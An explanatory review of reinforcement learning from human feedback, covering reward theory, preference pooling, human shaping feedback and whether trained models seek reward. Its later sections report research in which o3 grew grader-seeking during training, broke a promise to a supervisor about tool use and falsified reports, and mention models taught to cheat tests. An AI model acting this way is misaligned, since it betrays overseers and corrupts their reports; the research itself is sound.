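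Verifiable rewards remove that judgement, because a program checks the answer. Ziegler and colleagues had already used a small rule of this kind, giving a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. Lambert describes two openly documented recipes that show how quickly the method grew. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released in 2024, on about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, but only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. For DeepSeek R1, a 2025 Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, training with verifiable rewards was the main stage, repeated on reasoning problems until results stopped improving.

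Training recipes in 2026 are less uniform. Several laboratories train separate specialist models, each with a lot of reinforcement learning in its own field, then merge their skills into one model. The final model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities a specialist would have given to each next token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten such teachers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used nine. In this stage the final model, like Adaline, has a teacher that supplies the desired output, although the teachers learned partly from rewards. Lambert cautions that laboratories are far from unanimous about this method, and that the companies behind the most complex models, including ChatGPT and Claude, haven't published their full recipes.

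Verifiable rewards partly return to the control engineer's written objective. Someone defines success in advance, and the score has a known maximum and isn't an estimate of anyone's choices. But a test usually specifies much less than a cost function does. Suppose a program gives the cart 1 if it ends within 2 of the target and 0 otherwise. Runs A and B both receive 1, although one has a cost of 160 and the other 200, because the test ignores effort and everything else that happens along the way. The door of Thorndike's puzzle box gave a similar signal, since it either opened or stayed shut and didn't show the cat how close it had come.

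Many requests have no such test. In R1's second round of supervised training, DeepSeek took about a quarter of the examples from general requests rather than reasoning problems. In the last stage, it used verifiable rewards for the reasoning problems, and for everything else it used reward models fitted to preferences.

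## Are costs, rewards and preferences the same kind of quantity?

The optimiser that trained DeepSeek R1 treated both verifiable rewards and fitted preferences as numbers to increase. Many researchers see nothing wrong with this. Reversing the sign of a cost gives a reward, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that consistent preferences can be represented by a utility function, which can also serve as a reward. Lambert and colleagues disagree, arguing that optimisers rely on properties that costs and rewards have but human preferences lack.

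### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's **reward hypothesis** of 2004 is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the learner receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward.

The claim about intelligence could fail even if the claim about goals is true, since a reward can express a goal exactly and still be too rare to learn from. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert rejects *Reward is enough* because language models turned out to need preference models. But a chatbot trained with RLHF still learns by maximising a reward, so the need for preference models shows only that someone has to obtain the reward function first.

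In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which goals Sutton's hypothesis covers. They define a history as a record of everything a learner observed and did, and treat a goal as a preference between histories and between lotteries over them. If these preferences satisfy the four utility axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), every history has a utility. Splitting that utility into a reward for each step requires a fifth axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference.

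Write t·A for a history that starts with step t and continues as A. The axiom requires a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all continuations A and B, these two lotteries are equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

So putting the same step in front of any two futures multiplies the difference between them by the same factor, γ. The cart's original cost meets this condition with γ = 1. The first push, from 10 to 4, earns −136. From there, the future with a push of −2 earns −24, and the future with no push earns −32. A coin toss between the first push followed by the −24 future (−160 in total) and the −32 future alone averages −96. If the two futures are swapped, the options are worth −168 and −24, which also average −96.

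Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is Bellman's way of splitting a total, derived from preferences alone. Those preferences determine the reward except for its unit. Unlike scores fitted to comparisons, the reward has a meaningful zero, because the theory also includes comparisons of each history with an empty one. A positive reward means that a step is better than nothing happening.

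### Goals that one reward cannot express

Ordinary engineering goals can violate these axioms. Suppose the cart's motor overheats if the cost of pushes averages more than 50 per run, and the engineer wants the lowest cost of positions within that limit. Run A costs 40 in pushes and run B costs 100, so the engineer prefers A. Now suppose each option is replaced by an even chance of that run or run C, which costs nothing in pushes. The average cost of pushes falls to 20 for the mixture with A and 50 for the mixture with B, so both are within the limit. Their positions cost 210 and 200 on average, so the engineer now prefers the mixture with B. Adding the same chance of C to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A single number can therefore fail to capture a control engineer's goal, even when people's preferences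 between answers are not involved.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on what came before. In a version of one of their examples, a cart passes two signals, shows a red or a green lamp at each, and has the task of showing two different colours. Red then green must earn more than red then red, so green must earn more than red at the second signal. But green then red must also earn more than green then green, which requires red to earn more than green at the second signal, so no Markov reward can express this task.

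A Markov reward also cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the position. To test how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express.

The lamp problem disappears if the state includes the colour of the first lamp. Bowling and colleagues report that a similar addition repairs the original example, and that some goals involving risk need the same treatment. Lambert and colleagues cite the limits of Markov rewards as a difficulty for RLHF, but a chatbot's reward model scores the prompt and the entire answer together, so the score can depend on any part of the answer. The limits apply more to the robots that Christiano and colleagues trained, because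 the networks there scored single steps and added up the results. One could test how much this matters by training two versions of an agent on a task that depends on past actions, such as never contacting the same customer twice. One version would get a reward for each step, and the other a reward based on the full record.

Another response is to use several numbers instead of one. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that multidimensional Markov rewards can express more tasks than one-dimensional ones. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals work this way, with separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different prediction errors. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which goals with several objectives, or with a particular attitude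 to risk, reduce to a single Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues argue, however, that the extra expressive power always requires giving up at least one axiom. Their example is a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy, but has to take one route however many numbers it keeps.

### Which premises carry the objection

Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions that RLHF takes from older theories and six presumptions that they find implicit in its practice. Four of the ten do most of the work:

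- All preferences can be quantified.
- A higher reward means better behaviour.
- Changes in people's preferences over time and between contexts don't make a reward less useful.
- One model can represent many people by pooling their judgements.

If any of these is false, an optimiser can do its job perfectly and still produce answers that people wouldn't choose.

The other six presumptions are weaker grounds for complaint. One is that optimal solutions exist. Lambert and colleagues write that most cost or reward functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour, "whereas models of human preferences cannot". But with a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for the best policy for a given set of scores, though it can't show whether the scores are right. RLHF also doesn't need to reach the optimum with finite data, because a chatbot can be useful without being optimal. Nor does it need to learn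 equally from every comparison. Another presumption is that pairwise comparisons can serve as a basis for human values, but Ouyang and colleagues explicitly disclaimed that ambition for RLHF. The presumption that a model's only preferences come from the collected data is probably false, since a reward model starts as a language model and inherits its biases, but RLHF can work without it. Finally, RLHF doesn't require that preferences exist, only that people make choices when asked.

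Costs and rewards are also messier than the contrast suggests. The cart's cost has no upper limit, and engineers revise its weights. Lambert and colleagues expect costs and rewards to be fixed for each state and action, but the theory of Q-learning allows random rewards. A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. People's judgements change, so what matters is how far they move from that fixed score.

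### How stable and how widely shared are the judgements?

Lambert's post on Interconnects gives several reasons to expect preferences to drift. People tend to like what they see often, they repeat what has brought good results, and any change in their happiness fades. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested consistency by having ten people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Consistency was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better, although that difference could easily be chance in such a small sample.

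Either drift or ordinary noise could produce this figure. If a person has a fixed favourite in each pair and picks it 80 per cent of the time, the two choices will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Repeating the comparisons after an hour, a week and a year would distinguish the two, since drift would make agreement fall with time but noise would not.

Other studies measured agreement between different people. *TaP* (2025) compared human and machine ratings of 300 pairs of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed a public collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. The table lists their results beside the older figures.

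| Who agreed with whom | Reported | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's contractors with one another | 2022 | 72.6% |
| People with reward models, in several studies | 2020–22 | about 60–75% |
| People with one another, on 300 pairs | 2025 | nearly 80% |
| People with language models as raters, on the same pairs | 2025 | up to 90.3% |
| People with their own choices three days earlier | 2026 | 68.0% |
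| Two experts judging the same pair | 2026 | 49.9% |

These figures don't show a trend, because the studies used different pairs and treated ties differently. Some figures are also high because of filtering. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reported substantial agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 (0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but only after removing the 15 per cent of samples on which annotators could not reach a consensus.

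Reward models can do much worse on open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between reward-model scores and average human scores was 0.33, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order. The correlation was about zero in one subset of the most disputed answers.

Averages over many people are far steadier than individual judgements. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare different placements of an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, then repeatedly split the judgements into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisement had a label and 0.966 when it did not. This is good evidence that pooled judgements carry a real signal. But it can't show whether preferences change over time, because both halves come from the same period, and it doesn't show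 what a different group of people would say.

Jha compared experts' verdicts with crowd workers' on 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of the pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. Yet both groups' verdicts produced the same ranking of the six chatbots in the data. Jha calculates that this was partly luck, and that a similar ranking of ten chatbots would have an 86 per cent chance of differing somewhere between the groups. He suspects that the choice of group affects reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual pairs, but he did not train one to test this.

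He tested three language models as judges, and each agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges were also sensitive to framing, reversing their verdicts on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. Replacing people with machine raters therefore doesn't remove the problems that Lambert and colleagues raise.

### What pooling does to disagreement

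*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. Suppose that including this information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20 per cent. Users gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average, but four in five comparisons favour the answer that omits the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

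Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their **Borda count**, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. With more than two options, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a model flexible enough to give every option its own score.

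Suppose 60 per cent of the cart's viewers prefer run A to B and B to C. The other 40 per cent want the cart to get home and think A is a half-measure, so they prefer B to C and C to A. Each viewer's preferences are consistent, but nobody records which group a viewer belongs to.

| Run | Share of wins | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
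| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers run A to each of the others, but run B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 40 per cent. An optimiser maximising the score would choose B. Without run C, which no viewer ranks first, A would have scored highest.

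The larger group could also get A ranked first by lying. If its members claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who care about the outcome have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons don't measure. Suppose the larger group values runs A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 10 and 8. Run B then has a higher average than A, 5.2 against 1.8. If the values are instead 10, 2 and 0 for the larger group and 0, 3 and 2 for the smaller, A has the higher average, 6 against 2.4. Both cases produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however much of it there is.

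Pooling does give the right order when disagreement between people is just random noise, as Thurstone supposed, and the noise is of the same kind for every option. Asking people for numerical ratings would measure strength of feeling directly, but Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers use rating scales differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the strongest feelings could let a small group with extreme views decide the result.

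They tested the effects of pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both.

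### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a spread of possible scores. When they trained such models on the mixed data, the spreads showed that the scores depended on something missing from the text. In one version, the text explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 per cent for models trained on each half of the data separately. When answers to jailbreak prompts were judged by the average of their spread, even the best version of the new model chose the harmful answer slightly more often than the ordinary model did. Judging each answer by the bottom of its spread reduced the share of harmful choices to 13.4 per cent. With this method, the model picked the more helpful answer to harmless questions 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

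*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings of an answer often form separate clusters instead of varying around one average, and that the score distributions its model predicts more often have several peaks where people disagree more. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains machine raters to predict the whole range of human judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of conflicting data tended to pick up superficial cues such as text formatting, which is a practical reason not to mix such data.

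Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several weighted reward functions. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, the functions that agree with them should have a total weight of 0.6. For the cart, two functions do this exactly, one that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and one that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.4. Each function is then used to train a separate chatbot. The system can show users several answers, let them pick the chatbot that suits them, or choose a chatbot at random according to the weights. Finding a perfect set of functions is computationally hard in general, but Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set can come close. In their experiments, such sets matched people's disagreements better than any single reward function that always gives the same verdict could.

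Comparisons still don't determine who disagrees with whom. If every pair of runs splits the viewers evenly, half may rank the runs A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or half may rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Each viewer may also be choosing at random. Only repeated judgements from the same people could tell these cases apart. Models that give each answer an average and a spread have a related problem, since doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough quality labels to the comparisons.

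Once a model has captured the disagreement, someone must also decide what to do with it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method designed for diverse views can still select one acceptable answer and drop the others. People who use Bradley–Terry make that choice by default, and few of them think of the model as a voting rule.

### Does a useful objective have to be a true measure?

A defender of RLHF can accept most of this and reply that a reward only has to produce good behaviour. Samuel's term for piece advantage helped a learner without measuring what it was meant to achieve, and so did the reward for not being thirsty in the simulations by Singh, Lewis and Barto. Lambert and colleagues themselves describe a reward model as an optimisation target rather than an accurate representation of human values.

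Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give this reply a theoretical basis. They compare rewards to words and preferences to what the words mean. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviours in the same order. On this account, costs and rewards are the same kind of quantity, and a preference is what that quantity stands for. This fits the weights in the cart's cost, which express only what the designer wants. It fits Howard's catalogue problem less well, because a dollar of profit can be counted even if no one has compared two mailing policies.

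The account also shows that the practical reply leaves out whose preferences the reward represents. Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces means asking people again. InstructGPT passed that test even with contractors who had supplied no training data, which is evidence in its favour, but they had been hired for the same kind of work. A stricter test would take two groups known to disagree, such as Jha's experts and crowd workers, and train one chatbot on their pooled comparisons and a separate one on each group's own. New members of each group would then compare the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. If both groups liked the pooled chatbot about as much as their own, the objection to pooling would matter little in practice. If one group clearly preferred its own, the pooled score would be a useful objective for only some of the people it is meant to represent.

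## Does human feedback report a value or reinforce a behaviour?

When engineers fit a reward model to comparisons, they treat each choice as a noisy report of what an answer is worth. If so, it shouldn't matter how good the chatbot's other answers are. A psychologist of learning would expect it to matter, because a trainer uses rewards to change what the learner does next. Skinner's pigeon first got food for looking at the ball, and soon afterwards got nothing for the same look. These two responses would contradict each other if they were reports of what a look was worth, but they make sense as shaping because the bird could already do better.

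If people use feedback to report a behaviour's value, they should respond to that behaviour in the same way throughout training, apart from noise. If they use it to change behaviour, their responses should depend on what the learner usually does. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people rewarded machines by hand.

### An agent with 254 trainers

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes how users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, could train a program called Cobot that had its own account there. Every few minutes the program picked one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, raising a topic or starting a "roll call", a game in which everyone who shares a complaint repeats it. Any user could reward or punish the program with a command, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker signals. From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions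 and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave very few, but one, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions.

The program learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, which avoided some of the problems with pooling users' feedback. For User M it learned to choose a roll call 99 per cent of the time, which matched M's rewards, and its behaviour shifted towards roll calls whenever M was present. For most users, who gave little feedback, it learned almost no preference.

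The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to users getting bored with actions they had once enjoyed and to satisfied users no longer responding. User M and another keen trainer, User S, both had strong preferences, and both gave less feedback of either kind as Cobot learned them. Boredom may explain some of their silence too. But the reward that Cobot was supposed to increase fell while its behaviour moved closer to what these trainers had asked for. Isbell and colleagues therefore judged Cobot by its actions, much as Skinner counted lever presses rather than pellets.

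### Praise as an instruction

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) used a video game to study how people reward and punish a learning agent, a simulated robot. Its algorithm treated each reward as feedback on something the robot had already done. But Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also used rewards to guide what it did next. For example, when the robot is beside a bowl it needs, the player might send a reward to mean "yes, pick that up". The algorithm then strengthens whatever the robot did to get there, which may have been a wrong turn.

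The players also gave more praise than blame. A beginner that acts mostly at random probably makes more bad moves than good ones, so impartial feedback should have been mostly blame. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also report in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could guide it as well as reward it. In a second study, it learned significantly better on several measures. The players' earlier feedback had contained useful information, but the algorithm had processed some of it incorrectly.

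### How praise can produce a loop

When praise outweighs blame, an algorithm that maximises total reward over a long horizon can learn to put off finishing the task. Suppose a robot has to walk ten squares to a door, where the task ends. Its trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight to the door earns 10. Stepping back and then forward earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so a hundred such detours raise the total to 60. The best policy under these rewards is to walk back and forth for as long as possible, even though the trainer has judged every step correctly. If praise and blame were equal in size, the detours would earn nothing.

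Bradley Knox and Peter Stone avoided this problem with TAMER, a method they introduced in 2009. The learner predicts what feedback the trainer would give to each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future feedback, because a trainer who approves of a step has already considered where the step leads. With the numbers above, this learner always steps towards the door. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists TAMER among methods that interpret feedback as something like a value, meaning that it already reflects future consequences.

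An agent that gets a score for every step of a long task could get caught in this loop, but a chatbot that gets one score for a whole answer can't, because the whole answer counts as a single step.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's record

TAMER assumes that the same action deserves the same feedback throughout training. James MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) and found that people's feedback varied with the learner's current policy. A trainer may greatly reward a small improvement, then stop once it becomes routine.

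The cart example shows how such feedback affects a learner. The cart's three runs have rewards of −160, −200 and −300. Suppose the trainer's feedback is the difference in reward between the run the learner tries and the run it usually makes.

| Usual run | Run tried | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| C (−300) | B (−200) | +100 |
| B (−200) | A (−160) | +40 |
| A (−160) | A (−160) | 0 |
| A (−160) | B (−200) | −40 |

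A beginner gets strong praise for run B, but an expert gets blame for it. A program that treats feedback as a fixed value would record +100 for run B and +40 for run A. It would then go back to run B, at least until enough blame had accumulated, forgetting what it had just learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) mentions this kind of forgetting as a weakness of earlier methods.

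MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a different algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), in which the person takes the critic's place. As the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains, the feedback f is substituted for the TD error in the actor's update:

new w = w + α f × ∂ ln p(u | x) / ∂w

This is REINFORCE with f in place of r − b, so the baseline is the trainer's sense of what is normal for this learner. COACH converges to a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve) when feedback depends on the policy in this way. MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

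These results favour the psychologist's reading of hand-given rewards, but they don't apply directly to RLHF, where people usually compare two answers. A judge who rates runs relative to the usual one gives A and B +140 and +100 if the usual run is C, and 0 and −40 if it is A. A is ahead by 40 both times, so a baseline that shifts both ratings equally doesn't affect the comparison. Comparisons are therefore better suited to measurement than button presses are, although it's less clear what they measure.

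### Choosing by regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people who compare two clips prefer the one with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less **regret**, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. When actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the formula is

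regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the reward-to-go under the best policy. A clip has zero regret if every action in it was optimal.

Suppose a walker stands on square 3 of a corridor and wants to reach square 0. Each step earns −1, even if the walker stays put, but a step onto the muddy square 2 earns −2. The best route from square 3 earns −2 − 1 − 1 = −4. Three clips, each two steps long, start at square 3.

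| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 3 to 2 to 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Wait, 3 to 3 to 3 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Back, 3 to 4 to 5 | −2 | −6 | 4 |

The forward clip has the lowest summed reward of the three, because it includes the mud and ends before the walker gets any benefit, but it ranks best by regret. With the usual Bradley–Terry curve, the predicted chance that a viewer prefers the forward clip to the backward one is 27 per cent using summed reward and 98 per cent using regret.

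Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a task on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward, and policies trained on the regret assumption also tended to perform better. They also proved that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is enough to identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies, whereas choices based on summed reward may not be.

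The regret model has weaknesses too. It requires viewers to recognise a good decision, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than its outcome, so that buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

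*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) supports that suspicion. Its experiments tested whether people could be moved towards one model or the other. When people were encouraged to choose by summed reward, the change in V between the start and end of a clip influenced their choices much less. This helps engineers, who can ask for the kind of judgement their algorithm assumes, but it weakens the idea that a comparison simply reports a value people already had in mind.

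### Mistaking regret for reward

If people choose by regret but the analyst assumes they choose by summed reward, the scores fitted to single steps will be **advantages** rather than rewards. An action's advantage is its reward-to-go minus that of the best action in the same state, so the best action always gets 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this error. Many projects may have made it, since they collected real human choices and assumed summed reward.

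On the walker's path, every step forward has an advantage of 0, even the step into the mud, because moving forward is always the best choice. From square 3, waiting has an advantage of −1 and stepping back has −2. These scores are enough to choose the next step, but the zeros on the way to the goal don't show whether it would be worth laying a plank over the mud.

An optimiser that adds up these exact advantages goes straight to the goal, so the mistake can be harmless. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine where zero lies, because adding a constant to every step's score raises both clips' totals equally. Suppose the fitted scores are all 1.5 too high, so that a step forward scores 1.5 and waiting scores 0.5. Walking to the goal earns 4.5 and ends the run, while waiting earns 0.5 per step for as long as the horizon allows, so the optimiser would put off reaching the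 goal, like the robot that kept returning for more praise. A learner that only picked the highest-scoring step, as TAMER does, would go forward whatever the constant was.

The distinction mostly disappears in ordinary chatbot training. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if each answer gets a single score. The models can differ when people judge part of an answer or part of an agent's work.

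Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied regret to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, RePO, resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO) but also takes into account how the system that wrote the text would have continued. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RePO's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 60.1 per cent, compared with 33.9 for DPO and 55.8 for KTO, a method based on psychological research about gains and losses. On Arena-Hard, KTO did better, scoring 63.9 per cent to RePO's 60.1.

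In another test, Kim and colleagues cut the endings off correct solutions to mathematics problems and added training pairs that marked the cut versions as worse. The extra pairs raised a smaller DPO model's accuracy on school mathematics from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent. RePO's accuracy barely changed, staying at about 80 per cent, which suggests that its formula already favoured complete solutions. These results show that regret can be a useful training objective. They do not replicate the finding about how people choose, because the training preferences came from synthetic data or from checking which solutions were correct, and language models judged the chat benchmarks.

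### Turner's argument about reward

Training turns people's feedback into a reward, whatever they meant by it, but what the system comes to want as a result is a separate question. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. His argument concerned methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the reward determines the size and direction of changes to the policy's parameters. When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so. Those computations were probably about rubbish and bins, and the robot need not have any concept of reward.

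Turner rejected the objection that policies selected for high reward must want reward. He replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a policy that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks reward. He pointed out that evolution selected animals for their number of offspring without making them care mainly about that number. He also thought that convergence proofs like the one for Q-learning have little bearing on real systems, because they assume that every action is tried in every state, which no sensible robot would do.

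Turner concluded that designers should think of a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, not as a statement of what they want. This view fits the simulations by Singh, Lewis and Barto, in which the reward for not being thirsty was only a training aid. It fits a control engineer's cost function much less well, because a planner that uses a written cost function chooses actions to keep the cost low.

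The strongest reply concerns language models, which have read about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what a grader will accept, and this earns a higher score, the update will strengthen that reasoning through the mechanism Turner described. Such reasoning is also useful in almost every training task, unlike an interest in bins, which is useful in only one. In 2025, Turner accepted that he had overlooked what models learn before reinforcement learning, and said he now found reward-seeking more likely. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

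### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to please its grader will behave identically to one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

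The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It generally identified the party each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

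In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task.

| Stage of o3 training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to want the task finished | Broke it when the grader was said to want honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A model that acted only to finish the task would have broken its promise equally often in both conditions, and one that followed its developers' preferences would have broken it more often in the last column. The late model did neither. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced similar results.

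Reinforcement learning that had taught models to cheat on tests also made them more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference. The average shift in coding style towards that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader, and that steering the model away from that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This finding doesn't depend on invented documents.

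This is strong evidence against the broad claim that trained systems have no interest in what gets rewarded, but it doesn't refute Turner's narrower prediction. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases a grader to protect some other aim, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Following a grader's wishes also differs from tampering with the reward. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model trained on a series of easier ways to cheat almost never went on to alter its own reward function. The o3 results also come from a single training run. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the model break its promise less often than before at the early stage, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much.

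### Experiments that would settle it

To test whether human feedback depends on the learner's earlier performance, one could show people the same clip after some had watched the learner do worse, some equally well, and some better. Everyone would then rate the clip and compare it with a second one. If only the ratings changed with the earlier performance, comparisons would be the safer measurement. If the comparisons changed too, a reward model trained on several rounds of them would be fitted to judgments made on different scales.

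Testing Turner's prediction requires giving a model that nobody has told to seek reward a choice between completing a task without reward and getting reward without completing the task, across many kinds of work. Researchers could also test why reward-seeking grows. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) controls how often a model produces a chosen line of text before reinforcement learning starts, for instance by mixing that line with random film quotations in its training data. Researchers could use the same method to vary how often models reason about graders, then give them all identical training. If the models that began with more of this reasoning ended up more sensitive to the grader, reward would be strengthening an existing habit. Equal sensitivity across the models would make the rewards themselves the more likely source.

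## What is left of optimal control when the objective is learned?

RLHF still trains a model to increase a number, the reward. In optimal control, a better number means a better result, and Bellman's recursion gives a method for choosing early steps with later ones in mind. It isn't obvious that RLHF can use either idea, because its reward is only an estimate of what people would choose, and a chatbot usually receives it once, for a finished answer.

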